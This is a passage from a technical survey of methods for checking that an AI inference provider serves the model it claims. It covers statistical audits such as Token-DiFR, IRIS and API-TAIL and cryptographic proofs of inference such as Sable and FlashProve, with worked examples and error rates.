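Honest providers match the verifier at over 98 percent of token positions. A provider with slightly altered settings often matches at over 95 percent, so one short reply may not be enough to tell the two apart. The verifier therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

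Karvonen and colleagues report the results as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a deviating provider scores worse than one from an honest provider. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. They measured it with false alarms limited to 1 percent. When a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits each, the AUC passed 0.999 within 300 output tokens, or roughly 200 words. Subtler changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when a provider had compressed only the cache, which stores the model's work on earlier tokens, to 8 bits on two models with 8 billion parameters.

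The method adds no computing for the provider. At a price of a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs the verifier a few cents. But the provider has to let customers set the seed and use sampling software that the verifier can copy. Without the seed, the verifier can only measure how probable the reply's tokens are on average, which takes 5 to 10 times as much text to detect changes such as compression. Greedy decoding uses no random noise, so customers can already check greedy replies without the provider's help, but the result covers only greedy requests. If the model is closed, only the company that holds the weights can re-run it.

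### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A provider can make the check more sensitive by also sending some of its model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing each token. Activations change whenever the weights do, even if the model still picks the same token.

TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues (2025), records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. Activation-DiFR, a different fingerprint proposed by Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activations for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers or more, by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. The product is a list of only 2 to 32 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if two full lists are far apart, their short versions usually are too. The verifier runs the text through its own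 copy of the model, shortens the activations in the same way, and measures the distance between the two short lists. When detecting 4-bit compression of the model, this method's AUC passed 0.999 after two tokens, compared with about 300 tokens when checking the text alone.

The provider has to change its software and send the fingerprints along with the text. The amount of data needed depends on how subtle the deviation is and how closely the two sides' hardware matches. The table gives the smallest amounts that let Karvonen and colleagues detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, converted to a 500-token reply. The text of such a reply is about 2 kilobytes.

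| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, matching GPUs | 160 bytes | 310 bytes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, matching GPUs | 140 bytes | 280 bytes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 and verifier on H200 | 3.6 kB | 16 kB |

For this comparison they trained a separate detector for each deviation. TOPLOC as published uses a single threshold for all models, which they found too coarse to detect compression. According to Wu, Zhao and colleagues, a third scheme, SVIP, also uses a model's internal values but tests them with a secret verification task.

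A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran the text through the claimed model, because the activations depend only on the weights and on the text up to that point. The model need not have generated the text, since a letter written by a person would also match perfectly if the provider ran it through the right weights. Karvonen and colleagues regard this as a limit of every scheme based on internal values, but they think a provider has little to gain from exploiting it. A provider that served a compressed model to save money would still have to run the full model to compute the fingerprints.

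Token-DiFR fills this gap by checking the reply's tokens. Once the customer has fixed the seed, usually only one token is acceptable at each position, and rarely more than two or three are, so a long reply that passes is almost certainly what the claimed model would have written. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining both checks for the most demanding uses.

### Comparing two samples of replies

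A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights to run it, but can often get replies from a trusted source, such as the developer's own API. Model Equality Testing, the method behind the finding on 31 Llama endpoints, tests whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model with the same settings.

1. The verifier sends the same prompts, several times each, to the trusted source and to the service it wants to test.
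2. It scores how similar any two replies to a prompt are. One simple score counts the positions where both have the same character or token.
3. It calculates three averages: the similarity between two trusted replies (A), between two replies from the service (B), and between one of each (C).
4. It combines them as A + B − 2C, a quantity known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets come from the same source, C equals A and B on average, and the result is close to zero.
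5. It finds out how large the result gets by chance, for example by comparing many pairs of trusted samples with each other, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. If the service's result is higher, the verifier concludes that the two sources differ.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and two replies have a similarity score of 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The trusted model answers "blue" 80 percent of the time and "red" 20 percent, while the service answers each half the time. Then A is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, B is 0.5, and C is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The result is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

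One test takes 200 to 250 requests to the service and as many to the trusted source, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin combined ten tests for each verdict. On Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' test bed of known models, the method wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of honest samples and missed 18.7 percent of substitutes. It misses some substitutes because it looks for differences in the replies, and a closely related model may write very similar ones.

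### Asking for a single word

Longer replies use up a verifier's budget quickly, and much of the evidence is in the first token. Bruckner asked 165 models to name a random number, letter, colour, animal and so on, using ten tasks in four languages. The models' choices were far from random, and each model was biased in its own way. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 tries, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

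A model's fingerprint is its answer frequencies over all 40 questions. To test a service, the verifier measures the distance between the service's frequencies and a trusted fingerprint, and accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold. A lower threshold accepts fewer substitutes but rejects more honest services. The equal error rate, where the share of substitutes accepted equals the share of honest services rejected, was 7.3 percent with all 40 questions and 10.6 percent with 8 questions asked 15 times each (120 requests).

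An error rate of 7.3 percent is too high to base accusations on. If a regulator tested 1,000 services and 100 of them were cheating, it would catch about 93 cheats and flag about 66 honest services, so roughly four in ten accusations would be wrong. The test also works less well when the trusted fingerprint comes from a different provider, with the AUC falling from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, including some of the most capable, because their final word comes from a different process.

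*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each request by using a trusted source that reveals token probabilities, as some developers' own APIs do. The service under test only has to return text. The verifier sends it 12 prompts, 50 times each, and each prompt asks for a choice among a few digits. The verifier compares the observed frequencies qᵢ with the trusted probabilities pᵢ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of qᵢ × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), which is zero when the two agree. If the trusted model splits its answers 50/50 and the service splits them 60/40, the divergence is 0.02. For a 72/28 split it is 0.1.

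The divergence determines how many requests the verifier needs. The figures below are for a verifier that tests six services and wants a 90 percent chance of detection and at most a 5 percent chance of any false alarm.

| Average divergence | Requests per service |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,908 |
| 0.02 | 948 |
| 0.05 | 360 |
| 0.10 | 180 |

Wu, Ying and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash through the developer's API and six other providers. The 600 requests to each would cost about a third of a cent at the developer's prices. The developer's API passed with a score of almost exactly zero, while the other six all failed, with scores between 0.12 and 0.57.

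These scores didn't predict how useful the services were. The provider with the largest divergence completed 51 percent of a set of computer tasks, compared with 54 percent for the developer. Another provider, with a divergence of only 0.125, completed 37 percent, mostly because its attempts ran out of time. A failed test shows that a service differs from the reference, so a customer who cares about quality has to measure it separately.

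### When an operator reroutes only some requests

An operator who sends one request in ten to a cheaper model saves less money but is much harder to catch. In the colour example, if the service uses the trusted model for 90 percent of requests and the substitute for 10 percent, it answers "blue" 77 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the trusted model. The result of the two-sample test falls from 0.18 to 0.0018. If the operator reroutes a fraction ε of requests, the result is multiplied by ε², while its random variation stays about the same. The verifier therefore needs roughly 1/ε² times as many requests, or 100 times as many when ε is 10 percent.

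It can do better by looking for individual replies that the claimed model would hardly ever give. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do this in an audit called IRIS, which asks for strings of random digits or coin flips. They train a classifier on replies from the claimed model and from likely substitutes, and count a reply as a "tell" if it looks unlike the claimed model. If the substitute produces a tell with probability q, the number of requests that limits the chance of seeing none to δ is

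m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q).

With ε = 10 percent, q = 0.5 and δ = 5 percent, m is 60. Because m grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², it is 600 for ε = 1 percent. But the formula holds only if a single tell is enough to flag the service. To limit false alarms to 1 percent in a 60-request audit, the claimed model must produce a tell no more than once in 6,000 replies. If its replies overlap too much with the substitute's, the verifier has to count tells and compare rates, and the number of requests needed again grows with 1/ε².

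Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on every ordered pair of 17 commercial models, treating one as the claimed model and the other as the substitute. With 80 requests, 30 percent of them rerouted to the substitute, the audit detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average, with 1.7 percent false alarms. That average covers 218 of the 272 pairs. They excluded the other 54 because the two models' replies were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. IRIS can also estimate the share of rerouted requests, with an average error of about 4 percentage points if it has seen the substitute before.

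Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for unusual replies to ordinary questions. Their verifier needs the weights of the claimed model but only text from the service. Honest providers choose different temperatures, penalties for repetition and hidden instructions, and the method has to tolerate these choices. For each reply, the verifier calculates how surprising the text is to the claimed model, where the surprisal of a token with probability p is −ln p, and converts the total into a standard score:

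z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation.

If the claimed model wrote a reply, its score z is usually between −2 and 2. An honest provider's settings shift all the scores together, so the verifier picks the temperature at which they add up to about zero. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest set-ups produce. It finds this limit by running its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

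API-TAIL wrongly flagged at most 6.9 percent of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. When 10 percent of 200 requests were rerouted, it detected the rerouting at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 cases tested. Mei and colleagues also adapted Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and it then never detected 10 percent rerouting on short replies. Because they did the adapting themselves, the comparison may understate what the test's inventors could achieve. When the substitute was the previous version of the claimed model, running on the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected it in long replies at most 7 percent of the time, however many requests the verifier sent. It also failed to flag endpoints serving 4-bit weights when replies were short.

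### How many requests one audit takes

Suppose a customer pays for Qwen3.8-27B and suspects that the operator sends some requests to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older mixture-of-experts model that is cheaper to run. The customer sends ordinary prompts, limits the replies to 30 tokens, and applies API-TAIL. The table gives the method's chance of detecting the substitution in one audit.

| Share of requests rerouted | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
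|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 49% |
| 10% | 47% | 73% | 96% |
| 25% | 85% | 98% | 100% |

For 95 percent confidence, 200 requests are enough if the operator reroutes a quarter of them, and 400 are enough if it reroutes a tenth. If it reroutes 5 percent, the test detects the rerouting only about half the time, even with 400 requests. Detection is difficult at that rate because, with 200 requests, only about 10 replies come from the substitute, and the whole batch must contain at least 8 unusual replies to exceed the limit of 7.

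The customer could repeat the audit with new prompts. If each 200-request audit has a 23 percent chance of success, 12 independent audits would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success, using 2,400 requests and about 24 minutes on one GPU. Repetition also raises the chance of a false alarm. For 15 of the 17 honest Qwen endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.4 percent per audit, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 audits is below 5 percent. For the endpoint with the highest rate, 3.5 percent, that chance is about 35 percent. That endpoint belongs to the model's own developer, which applies an unusual penalty for repeated text.

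A customer of a closed model can't use this method and has to rely on a cruder comparison. Wu, Zhao and colleagues simulated mixtures of replies from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company, and applied their 25-question test. The test never detected the substitution when 10 percent of replies came from Luna. It detected it 4 percent of the time when the share was 25 percent, 78 percent of the time at 50 percent, and every time at full replacement. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker substitute, the test detected the substitution 47 percent of the time at a 10 percent share and every time at 25 percent. The researchers had picked the questions using replies from the same substitutes, so these rates are probably optimistic.

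| Method | What the verifier needs besides the replies | Size of the check | Published detection result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed, the provider's sampling method | 300 tokens | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit compression | Held to 1% |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, fingerprints from the provider | 2 tokens | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit compression | Held to 1% |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from a trusted source | 200 to 250 requests per test | 81% for full substitution on one test bed | 4.7% |
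| Single-token fingerprints | Trusted answer frequencies | 120 requests | 89% for full substitution | 10.6% |
| Ventor-QTest | Token probabilities from a trusted source | 600 requests | Flagged all six outside providers | Passed the developer's own API |
| IRIS | Replies from a trusted source and likely substitutes | 80 requests | 85% at 30% rerouting, for pairs of models it can tell apart | 1.7% |
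| API-TAIL | Weights | 200 requests | At least 69% at 10% rerouting, in 13 of 16 cases | At most 6.9% |

### If the provider expects to be tested

A provider who can tell test requests from ordinary ones can treat them differently, so a pass on a text-only test is weak evidence if the provider is determined to pass. A failure is still useful evidence, because a well-calibrated test rarely fails an honest service. A customer who sees repeated failures has good grounds to ask for an explanation or switch providers. The tests also catch operators who aren't trying to hide anything, such as a company whose software has a bug or a reseller who assumes that nobody checks. An audit costs a few cents, so a customer can repeat it every week.

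A customer who has the model's weights can run Token-DiFR on replies from its own work, chosen at random afterwards, instead of sending special test requests. It must have set the seed when it made the original requests. API-TAIL needs only one reply per prompt, so in principle the customer could apply it to its own traffic too. For a closed model, a customer who wants assurance about each reply needs something from the operator, such as a cryptographic proof.

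## Proving cryptographically which model wrote a reply

An operator can prove which model wrote a reply without revealing the model's weights. It publishes a commitment to the weights once. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary CPU without having the weights. Such a proof is called a zkSNARK, where "zk" (zero-knowledge) means that it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that they produce the reply.

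The main obstacle has been proving overhead, the computing needed to make a proof divided by the computing needed to run the model. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 or more. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which has an overhead of 72 to 94 for a model with 400 billion parameters, but that figure compares proving with only one part of serving a reply.

### Turning the model into integer arithmetic

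A cryptographic proof uses exact equations, but models run in floating point, where the result depends on the order of additions. Designers of proof systems therefore replace the model with an integer copy, representing each weight as an integer multiplied by a shared scale. With a scale of 1/64, for example, a weight of 0.3 becomes 19, since 19/64 is about 0.297. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system in which the inputs to a matrix multiplication are integers from −127 to 127 and every rounding follows a fixed rule, including the ones that decide the next token.

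The equations use only remainders after division by a large prime number p, much as a clock keeps only the remainder after division by 12. Sable's p is 2,130,706,433, which is small enough for a GPU to handle quickly. An equation can hold for remainders and still be false for the numbers themselves, so the proof must also show that no intermediate result grows too large for p. Older systems such as zkLLM used primes hundreds of bits long, which leave plenty of room for large results but require many more chip operations for each multiplication.

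### Checking a matrix product at one random point

Most of the computation in running a model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum of weights multiplied by inputs. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that such a sum is correct without the verifier adding it up.

Take four weights, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four inputs, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The prover claims that the sum of their products is 23. Number the four positions with pairs (x, y): (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula 1 + 2x + y then gives the weights and 1 + x + y gives the inputs, so the claim is that

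g(x, y) = (1 + 2x + y)(1 + x + y)

adds up to 23 over the four positions. The formulas also have values at points such as (3, 2), where the lists have no entry, and the protocol makes use of that.

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4x² + 9x + 5. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 18, add up to 23. It then picks a random x, say 3, where the formula gives 68.
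2. The prover sets x to 3 and sends g(3, y) = y² + 11y + 28. The verifier checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 28 and 40, add up to 68. It picks a random y, say 2, where the formula gives 54.
3. The verifier works out g(3, 2) from the two original formulas. The weights give 9, the inputs give 6, and 9 × 6 is 54, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 24 instead. It can't send the true formula in step 1, so it sends something like 4x² + 10x + 5, whose values 5 and 19 add up to 24. At x = 3 this gives 71 instead of 68, so the prover has to send another false formula in step 2, for example y² + 14y + 28. At y = 2 that gives 60, but the verifier calculates 54 itself and rejects the claim.

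Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points. Real systems have the verifier pick from a very large set. Sable's has about 2¹²⁴ values, so for a sum of a million terms, the chance that a false claim passes is at most about 40 in 2¹²⁴.

The protocol saves nothing with four terms, but each doubling of the number of terms adds only one round, so a million terms take 20 rounds. The verifier needs only one value of the weights formula, not the list of weights, and the prover supplies that value by opening its commitment. The inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the prover backs up their value with another sumcheck for that layer, and repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows.

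One sumcheck covers a whole matrix product, not just one entry. The prover treats the table of results as one formula, and the verifier asks for its value at a random point. That value combines all the entries, so a single wrong entry changes it at almost every point.

### Lookup tables for the other steps

Models also use exponentials, square roots and similar functions, which would take many additions and multiplications to express. For these, the two sides agree on a table that lists every allowed input with its correct output. The prover then shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

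Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Let the numbers 2, 5 and 7 stand for three pairs in the table, and suppose the prover used 2, 5 and 2. It commits to a count for each table entry, which here is two, one and zero. The verifier then picks a random Z, say 10, and checks that

1/(10 − 2) + 1/(10 − 5) + 1/(10 − 2) = 2/(10 − 2) + 1/(10 − 5) + 0/(10 − 7).

Both sides equal 0.45. If the prover had used 3, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 3), and no counts could make the two sides agree except at a few unlucky values of Z. The prover uses sumchecks to prove the two long sums, so the verifier doesn't add them up either.

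### Opening the commitment

The verifier still needs the value of the weights formula at a random point, and that value depends on every weight. An ordinary Merkle tree over the weights would not help much, because the verifier would have to open all of it.

Before hashing, the prover therefore encodes the weights with an error-correcting code. A Reed–Solomon code treats a block of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's values at, for example, 2n points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than n points, so changing one weight changes more than half of the recorded values. The prover builds its Merkle tree over these values, and the verifier opens a small number of them at random to check that they fit the claimed result. Sable opens each column of data at 153 places, and the chance that a false claim passes the whole proof is about 2⁻¹⁰³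 per attempt.

In practice, the prover gets its random numbers by hashing everything it has produced so far, instead of receiving them from a verifier. This turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later. A dishonest prover can't choose these numbers, but it can start again and get new ones. The chance that a false proof passes on one attempt must therefore be so small that cheating is unlikely to succeed even after a huge number of attempts. At 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, a prover who tried 2⁶⁰ times would have about a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success.

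### Where the computing goes

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in running a model, but not in proving the run. Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model. When one of its layers processes 4,096 tokens, multiplying two of the matrices takes about 580 billion individual multiplications. The prover's work in the sumcheck grows only with the size of those two matrices, which together hold about 160 million numbers.

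Most of the prover's work comes from the intermediate results. One matrix product has about 113 million entries, and the prover must show that it rounded each of them correctly. Over the whole model, Sable commits to about 83 billion intermediate values and makes 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens, or roughly 20 million values and 26 million lookups per token.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists other reasons why proving is slow. AI chips are built for low-precision multiplication, while proofs need exact arithmetic with remainders, and until very recently provers left the fastest parts of a GPU idle. The prover also has to encode and hash everything it commits to. With longer inputs, the intermediate values no longer fit in the GPU's memory, so the prover has to move them in and out or recompute them.

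Proving time grows faster than text length because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens, but 253 seconds to prove the same number of tokens split into four sequences of 4,096. Proving a single 4,096-token request took 92.5 seconds, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents of GPU rental.

### From zkLLM to the systems of 2026

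zkLLM, published in 2024, proved models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, it took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing that work from 2024. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report, summarises a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois, whose group works on such proofs. In it, Chen described how researchers had been closing the gap over the previous two years.

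A model generates a reply one token at a time, so a method that proves a single pass of the model would need a separate proof for each token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) avoids this by proving all the generated tokens together. The prover then has to prove only one pass over the finished text, the same shortcut that a Token-DiFR verifier uses. DeepProve's published speeds are for small models on ordinary processors: 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

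Sable also covers a whole reply. Its proof shows that the model chose each token correctly, including any random draws from a seed the customer helps set, and that the reply stopped where it should have. Without the check on stopping, an operator could cut replies short and still send valid proofs. However, anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out the model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open-weight models, and only when an auditor can download a 135 MiB proof and spend 19 seconds checking it.

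| System | Model | Hardware | Proving speed | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 tokens/s | One pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve (2026) | 270 million | One processor-only server | 1.4 tokens/s | All tokens of a reply |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 tokens/s | All tokens of a reply, the random draws and the stopping point |
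| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | One H100 GPU | 110 tokens/s | One output token by default |

The speeds count every token the model processed, including the prompt's. After adjusting for model size, Solberg finds that zkLLM took about 30 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, Sable 0.5 to 0.75 and FlashProve 0.56. Faster GPUs account for part of the improvement since 2024. The systems also prove different things, since zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights and Sable does not.

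### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two examples of what FlashProve should catch: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

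The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. It uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the prover's work grows with that smaller number. The prover loads the weights from main memory a few layers at a time, so it can run on one 80 GB GPU, with about 290 GB of main memory.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's main measurements. The provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and each customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once. The prover then handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request, the longest FlashProve accepts, is 18.78 MB. A customer can check it in 17 seconds using 24 processor threads or 21 seconds using one.

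The provider generates the proofs after sending the replies, and it reaches full speed only by proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 requests takes about 221 to 226 seconds. Proving a single request alone slows to about 17 tokens a second, or 59 seconds for 1,024 tokens. The provider must also renew its commitment to the weights periodically, because each commitment keeps them hidden for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

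A server first reads the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then generates the reply with a separate pass for every token. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to prefill alone, on eight H100s running the serving program vLLM. At 72 times the proving speed, each of those GPUs would read about 8,000 prompt tokens a second.

Generating a token takes far longer than reading one. In one of Solberg's measurements, ordinary software took 0.46 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and about 0.6 seconds to generate 15 more. If one proof covered a long reply, its overhead relative to all the work of serving that reply would therefore be lower than 72.

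By default, one FlashProve proof shows that a single output token is the model's most probable continuation of the text before it. Proving every token of a 100-token reply this way would require 100 proofs. At the published speeds, these would take about 15 minutes to generate on an H100 and about 28 minutes to check, and they would fill 1.9 GB. Solberg describes an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule than requiring each token to be the most probable. FlashProve doesn't check random draws, and it doesn't detect when the operator has cut a reply short.

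These limits matter less to an auditor who checks a few replies at random than to a customer who wants proof of every reply.

### Proving a copy of the model

FlashProve, Sable and zkLLM all prove claims about an integer copy of the model, while most services run the model in floating point. An operator can avoid this mismatch by serving the integer copy itself. Sable's proofs would then describe exactly what customers receive. Solberg wrote a serving program for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B. With 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79 percent of the speed of the same model in FP8, an ordinary 8-bit format, and took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. The copy was slightly less accurate than the original, scoring 81.8 percent instead of 83.2 on a broad knowledge test and 88.0 instead of 88.6 on school mathematics problems.

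If the operator keeps serving the ordinary version of the model, its tokens will sometimes differ from those of the copy used for the proof. On a standard test text, Sable's copy differed from the original in its most probable next token at 13.7 percent of positions, compared with 4.5 percent for the FP8 version. FlashProve's copy differed from the original at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another.

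If each token independently has a 6.8 percent chance of disagreeing with the copy, an honest 100-token reply would match the copy throughout less than once in 1,000 tries. The real match rate is probably higher, because a model usually predicts its own text with more confidence than text from other sources. Even so, an honest operator would often have no valid proof to send for a long reply.

A looser rule for accepting tokens would let more of the honest replies pass, but it could also let some dishonest ones through. Song adds that failed proofs can leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden values inside the model. A customer who sent enough requests could learn something about those values from the pattern of failures.

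### Proving only samples

An operator can reduce the extra computation by proving only some of its replies, as in IMMACULATE, the auditing scheme mentioned earlier. With an overhead of 72, proving one request in 7,200 would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to read prompts. A service with a million requests a day would then make about 139 proofs. If each proof covered a whole reply and the operator had secretly rerouted 1 percent of requests, a day's proofs would have about a 75 percent chance of exposing it. As in other spot checks, the replies to prove must be chosen after the operator has sent them, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

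A check can also sample parts of the computation behind a single reply. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover opens its commitment to the model's intermediate values only along a few random paths through the network. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds for an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B. Like other spot checks, the method can miss small deviations.

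FlashProve-Next combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and doesn't need an integer copy of the model. The operator commits to the weights in the format it actually serves, and the serving software records intermediate values as it runs. Afterwards, a background prover commits to the record and proves that each step in a random sample is within a rounding tolerance of the exact result. Each check starts from the recorded inputs of that step, so rounding errors don't build up across steps. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest results fell outside the tolerances.

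The number of samples needed depends on how much bad computation the system tolerates and how many attempts a dishonest prover can make. By the spot-check formula, k random samples all miss a false fraction f of the computation with probability (1 − f)^k. Suppose the system must catch any prover who falsifies half of the computation, with an acceptable failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If the prover gets one attempt, 40 samples are enough, because each sample halves the chance that the prover goes undetected.

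But the samples come from a hash of the prover's own commitment, so a dishonest prover could try again until it got a favourable sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. The chance per attempt then has to be 2⁻¹⁰⁴, which requires 104 samples, and the general formula is

k = (40 + 64) / log₂(1 / (1 − f)).

Song's own numbers are slightly higher. The system also draws three separate sets of samples from the computation and the generated tokens, which triples the total.

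| Fraction of false work the system must catch | Samples per set | Total samples | Proving cost compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Taking the random numbers from an outside source reduces the number of attempts a prover can make. For 2³⁰ attempts and a failure rate of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), Song needs 153 samples in total.

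The default setting is 50 percent, so an operator could falsify just under half of the work in every reply and still pass. Song defends this choice by arguing that the usual ways of saving money affect nearly all of a reply. Routing a request to a cheaper model, for example, makes every step false. This argument is weaker against an operator who has studied the check and aims for just under the limit, although that operator would have to keep both models running. Song also excludes some ways of skipping work from the guarantee. These could save a large share of the computing on long prompts, so a verifier can't rely on the stated limit there.

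FlashProve-Next is not yet a faster replacement for FlashProve. Its 153-sample proof for a model with 600 million parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, while FlashProve needs 59 seconds for one request to a model that uses about 27 times as many parameters per token. The two tests used different GPUs and text lengths. Checking a proof is much faster, at about 10 milliseconds for one type. Song has not yet shown that the version behind these figures keeps the weights hidden.

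The customer's computer can also do part of the work. In *Maverick* (2026), a system unrelated to the Llama model of that name, the customer's machine sends the large matrix multiplications to the server, checks the answers and computes the rest itself. The server only runs ordinary inference, so there is no proving overhead. However, the customer has to store part of the model, which an operator of a closed model is unlikely to allow.

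### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment fixes a model's weights but not its product name, so an operator could commit to a small model, sell it under a large model's name, and still send a valid proof with every reply.

For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the one the operator provides. Solberg warns that the customer must never rely on the operator alone for the commitment, and suggests a public registry.

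For a closed model, a third party has to establish what the commitment stands for. An auditor could inspect the weights under a confidentiality agreement and compute the commitment from them. An outside evaluator could instead test the model through its API and ask for a proof with each reply. If customers later receive proofs under the same commitment, they know that the evaluator's results apply to the model they are using. Pogorelec points out that evaluators now cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves, and these proofs address that problem. The operator has to publish a new commitment whenever it updates the model, so the tests would have to be repeated.

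The proof also applies to one exact sequence of tokens. Many services add hidden instructions before the customer's prompt, and a proof that covers them is no use to a customer who can't see them. Sable's verifier rejects the proof unless the operator discloses the whole sequence. FlashProve-Next keeps the instructions secret but includes them in the commitment, so the operator can't change them unnoticed.

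A proof's security also depends on mathematical assumptions. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, which the security analysis treats as perfectly random. No real function is, but cryptographers have long experience with this simplification. Hash-based proofs should also withstand quantum computers, according to Anthropic, but the elliptic-curve methods in zkLLM would not.

Software bugs are probably a more immediate risk. If the verifier's code omits a single condition, a false claim may pass even if the protocol itself is sound. Solberg tested for this by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and confirming that the verifier rejected every altered version, but such tests can only find the kinds of error that someone thought to try.

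Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++, which agreed with the Lean version on every test proof.

Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise an exact match between the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. A person still has to check that the Lean statements describe the intended claim, and the team supplies an interactive tool to help. The formal checking does not cover the prover. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the weights or make honest proofs fail. A customer who doubts the C++ program can run a disputed proof through the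 Lean verifier.

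## Proving cryptographically how a model was trained

A proof of inference ties a reply to committed weights, and a proof of training shows how those weights were produced. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defines what a proof of training should establish. The prover must show that it holds a model and a dataset that match separate published commitments, and that running a stated algorithm on that dataset produced that model. The verifier sees neither the weights nor the data. The guarantee covers every training step instead of a random sample. The prover can reuse the model commitment in later proofs of inference, which would link a customer's reply to the training behind it.

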